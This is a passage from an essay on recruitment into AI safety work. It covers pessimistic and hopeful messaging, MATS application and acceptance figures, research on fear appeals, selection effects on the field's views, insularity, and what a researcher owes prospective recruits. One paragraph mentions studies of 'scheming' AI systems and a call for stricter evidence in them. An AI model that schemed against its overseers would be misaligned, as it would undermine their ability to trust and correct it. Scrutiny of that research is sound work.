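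Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, tried a different message in 2023. He agreed that the work was not on track, with about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. But he thought the problem was solvable. He argued that the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was hardly any evidence that alignment was too hard. He wanted an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use.

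His readers got much the same bad news as Yudkowsky's readers, plus a reason to think they could change the outcome. One of his readers objected that believing in a solution was dangerous, because it encouraged companies to keep building and led politicians to assume that clever people were dealing with the problem. If so, a hopeful message could bring in researchers while weakening support for a halt.

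### More applicants than places

The MATS fellowship pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* (2025). If these figures cover the same period as the twentyfold rise, the number of places grew about 2.6 times.

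Growth since then has been slower and less steady. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, then 878, 1,454 and 1,296 for the next three programmes, and 2,210 for summer 2026, so applications less than doubled in two years. Some people apply more than once, so the number of newly interested people has grown less than the number of applications. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 after removing duplicates, of whom 126 (5.7%) received offers.

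The field has grown more slowly than interest in joining it, and probably doubled between 2022 and 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 1,100 full-time workers and fits growth rates of 21% a year for technical workers and about 30% for everyone else, which imply about 570 people in 2022. It compares its count with an estimate of 400 for 2022, which would mean the field nearly tripled, but the extra growth probably came from better counting. One commenter thought the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, technical safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the people working on AI.

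Public alarm rose sharply in September 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention after Jacob Coxon resigned and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. There seem to be no published figures yet on whether more people then applied to work on AI risk. Application numbers for MATS's autumn programme can't reflect any such increase, because applications closed on 7 June.

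The earlier growth doesn't show that pessimism recruits people. Pessimism and recruitment both increased after 2022, but over the same period ChatGPT made AI famous, the technology improved quickly, and donors paid for more training places. Pay may matter too, because experience in safety research can lead to a job at a company like OpenAI. Transformer reports that OpenAI pays its median technical employee about five times what the average doctoral student in computer science earns. If these factors multiplied the number of potential applicants by 2.5 while pessimism put off one in five of them, applications would still have doubled.

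MATS applicants' choices suggest that most of them don't think technical work is hopeless. In summer 2026, 76% selected the track for experimental research and 20% the track for policy and strategy, though they could choose more than one. But people who agree with Yampolskiy may be applying to campaign groups instead of MATS.

### What research on frightening messages finds

Experiments are a better guide to the effects of blunt recruiting than the Ernest Shackleton advertisement its supporters sometimes cite, though most of the experiments are about health. The explorer supposedly offered low wages, bitter cold and a doubtful return, and received a great many replies, but nobody has found the original advertisement.

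In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. She thought people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. People who answer yes to both act against the danger. The others try to get rid of their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

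By this account, "Every plan will fail" is a terrible recruiting message because it implies that nothing a recruit could do would work. "Nobody has a plan" could attract people or put them off. A confident mathematician may think her ideas are needed, while someone with no relevant training may conclude that they have nothing to contribute. Aschenbrenner's message offered an action that might work, at least to readers who already knew machine learning.

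In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues pooled experiments with about 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 if the message also told people they could do something effective, and 0.21 if it didn't. About 58% of people who received a message that was only frightening would score above the comparison group's median, compared with about 67% of those whose message also offered a remedy.

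So a remedy helped, as Witte expected, but fear had some effect without one, and Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and his colleagues had found less encouraging results in 2013, in a much smaller set of experiments. They included only those that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured what people did afterwards. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about it.

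We can't infer much about careers from any of this. Getting a vaccine takes an hour and protects the person who gets it, whereas working on AI risk takes years and will almost certainly not decide whether the person doing it survives. Tannenbaum's team found that fear affected one-time actions more than repeated ones. Madalina Vlasceanu and her colleagues tested climate messages in 63 countries and found a similar pattern. Gloomy messages increased information sharing on social media the most, but none of the messages made participants do more of a tedious task that earned donations for tree planting, and several made them do less.

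An average effect can also mislead a recruiter who needs only a few people. Suppose a mild talk leaves 1,000 students slightly more interested in AI safety and leads three of them to apply. A frightening talk to the same students might put off 300 and still lead six to apply. The frightening talk would look worse in a survey but bring in twice as many applicants. Neither the survey nor the number of applicants would show whether those who applied would still be working on the problem two years later.

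A training programme could test how its advertisements affect who applies. It could truthfully tell each reader that many experts expect failure and that newcomers have done useful work, with the order of the two statements chosen at random. It would then need to track applicants for several years, because a message that attracts frightened people might also attract people who burn out.

### Whose opinions remain

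Pessimism also affects whose opinions a survey of the field collects. People may leave because they think the problem is hopeless, or never join because they think it is easy. In the invented example below, 100 people consider working on AI risk. None of them changes their mind, but the average p(doom) among those who do the work depends on who stays away.

| Who works on AI risk | p(doom) of 5% | p(doom) of 40% | p(doom) of 95% | Average |
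|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who considered it | 40 people | 40 people | 20 people | 37% |
| Most people who think it easy stay away | 10 | 40 | 20 | 51% |
| Most people who think it hopeless leave | 40 | 40 | 5 | 27% |
| Both | 10 | 40 | 5 | 39% |

When both groups stay away, the average p(doom) changes little, but the field looks much more united. The share of people who put it at 40% rises from 40% to 73%. An outsider might think researchers had come to agree by studying the evidence.

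Training programmes probably add to this effect. MATS tells applicants that it wants people who are genuinely committed to alignment, security and responsible governance, and who already know the main arguments about AI risk. In a review of its selection process, MATS (2026) recommends continuing to score applicants on their "theory of change", or how they expect their work to reduce the risk. These criteria suit a charity whose purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks, but applicants will struggle to meet them if they think the danger is exaggerated or that nothing can reduce it.

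Similar selection happens at AI companies. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points out that many of the people there who expect AI to improve itself rapidly were among the first to bet on its progress. They have been right many times, which is a good reason to listen to them. But that record is also why they work there, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. Lambert himself thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he isn't a neutral judge.

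A group's views can also drift for reasons other than selection. A commenter on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* thought Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than most safety experts, and attributed the growing gloom on LessWrong to his influence, to selection, and to "internet cabin fever". Unlike persuasion, selection can shift a group's average view without anyone changing their mind. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates every year, including those who leave, rather than survey whoever is working in the field at the time.

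Selection in who joins the field is a reason to examine the arguments themselves, and to ask people who know them well but chose to work on something else what they think. It doesn't show that the field is wrong: most people who study volcanoes think volcanoes are important, and they still know more about eruptions than anyone else.

### Tone and closeness

Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics used to be suspicious of AI safety, as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Lambert makes a similar complaint about the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic. He writes that he and his friends find that people there work with a "religious energy" and are often out of touch.

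Saphra was mostly describing the past. She also said that safety had become very popular in universities, which had no trouble finding students for it. So the field's manner has not kept many young people away, though it may have made some established academics slower to take the subject seriously.

Critics also object to how closely members of the AI safety community live and work together. Transformer reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco area typically have friends, former colleagues or partners at other safety groups and at the AI companies. A few donors pay for much of the work, including Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so publishing the article was not in Transformer's financial interest.

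The belief that little time remains makes the field more closed. A researcher who expects AGI within two years has little patience for academic publishing, which can take months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the forefront of AI is like three years elsewhere. Many researchers therefore post their work online, often on LessWrong, where the people most likely to comment already share their worries. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

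This can lower the quality of the work. Academics who study language models complained to Transformer that newcomers studying how models work internally keep reinventing older methods. A group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" AI systems with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language saw it in ambiguous behaviour. The group wants stricter evidence because it thinks the danger is serious.

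Defenders of the field's reliance on personal ties say it saves time. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, explained that he has to vet a stranger from scratch but can just message someone he knows. Academic review has problems too, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. And when hardly anyone else took the subject seriously, safety researchers had little choice but to rely on one another.

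These are good reasons to share results quickly, but weaker reasons to hire mainly from one's own circle. In MATS's review, a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type. Such references may well be informative, because the people who write them know the work, but a good engineer who has never met anyone in the field will find one hard to get. MATS (2026) says it looks for talented people whom the usual routes might overlook, and its co-director, Ryan Kidd, hopes the field can become a "much broader church".

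Kidd thinks the field's growth depends mainly on finding more people who can start organisations, build up the field and give out grants. MATS gets more than 17 applicants for every offer, so a message that puts off some beginners may do little harm. Putting off experienced managers, sceptical academics or civil servants would do more harm, because the field has fewer of them and they have good careers to lose.

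### What to tell a recruit

Ruth, the hypothetical researcher who puts humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe at 3%, has agreed to speak to a university class about careers in AI safety. She wants more people to join the field but expects them to fail. If a student believes her, they might give up a secure career for a job that achieves nothing.

If Ruth leaves out her estimate, the students will still find out what she thinks when they start working with her, and those who joined because they expected to succeed may leave. Students may also choose the wrong work. Someone who thinks there is plenty of time might begin a six-year doctorate when Ruth would advise a year of policy work. Both harms weaken the expected-value argument for silence, which is that honesty could lose the field two good researchers. Above all, the students would be giving up years of their lives on her advice without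 knowing what she believed.

Doctors face a similar problem when they recruit patients for early drug trials like the one Bess and Alan joined. They have to tell people that the drug will probably not help them, and many patients still join. Students can make the same choice if Ruth tells them that she expects to fail and why she thinks the work is worth doing anyway.

Ruth should also tell students that many well-informed people disagree with her. Dalrymple's p(doom) is below 5%, while hers is 97%. If she gave only her own number, students might mistake it for the field's opinion, and if she gave only lower ones, they would be misled about hers. It would help to explain what she means by failure, since a student who learns that she expects time to run out may reasonably decide to campaign for more time.

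A 20-year-old considering this work needs to know how likely she is to find a job, as well as how likely humanity is to survive. MATS turned down about 94% of its applicants in summer 2026, including many capable people. According to MATS's review, selecting from applications is very noisy, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone has no talent for the work. Students should hear this before they apply, along with what they could do if nobody hires them.

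Urgency makes it easy to skip that part. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* tells readers not to act rashly and that they may not be able to contribute yet. Its author also thought that anyone considering loans for a new degree should first be quite convinced by the arguments themselves, not just by popular opinion on LessWrong. A student with family money can spend a year finding out whether she is any good at research, but one who supports her parents might do better to try a part-time course or apply for a grant before she gives up her income.

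Ruth has a stake in what students decide, because each one who joins makes her own choice seem more sensible. She should admit this and suggest that they also talk to someone who left the field. If a student thinks it over and decides to become a nurse, Ruth shouldn't ask whether the student is more than 99% sure.
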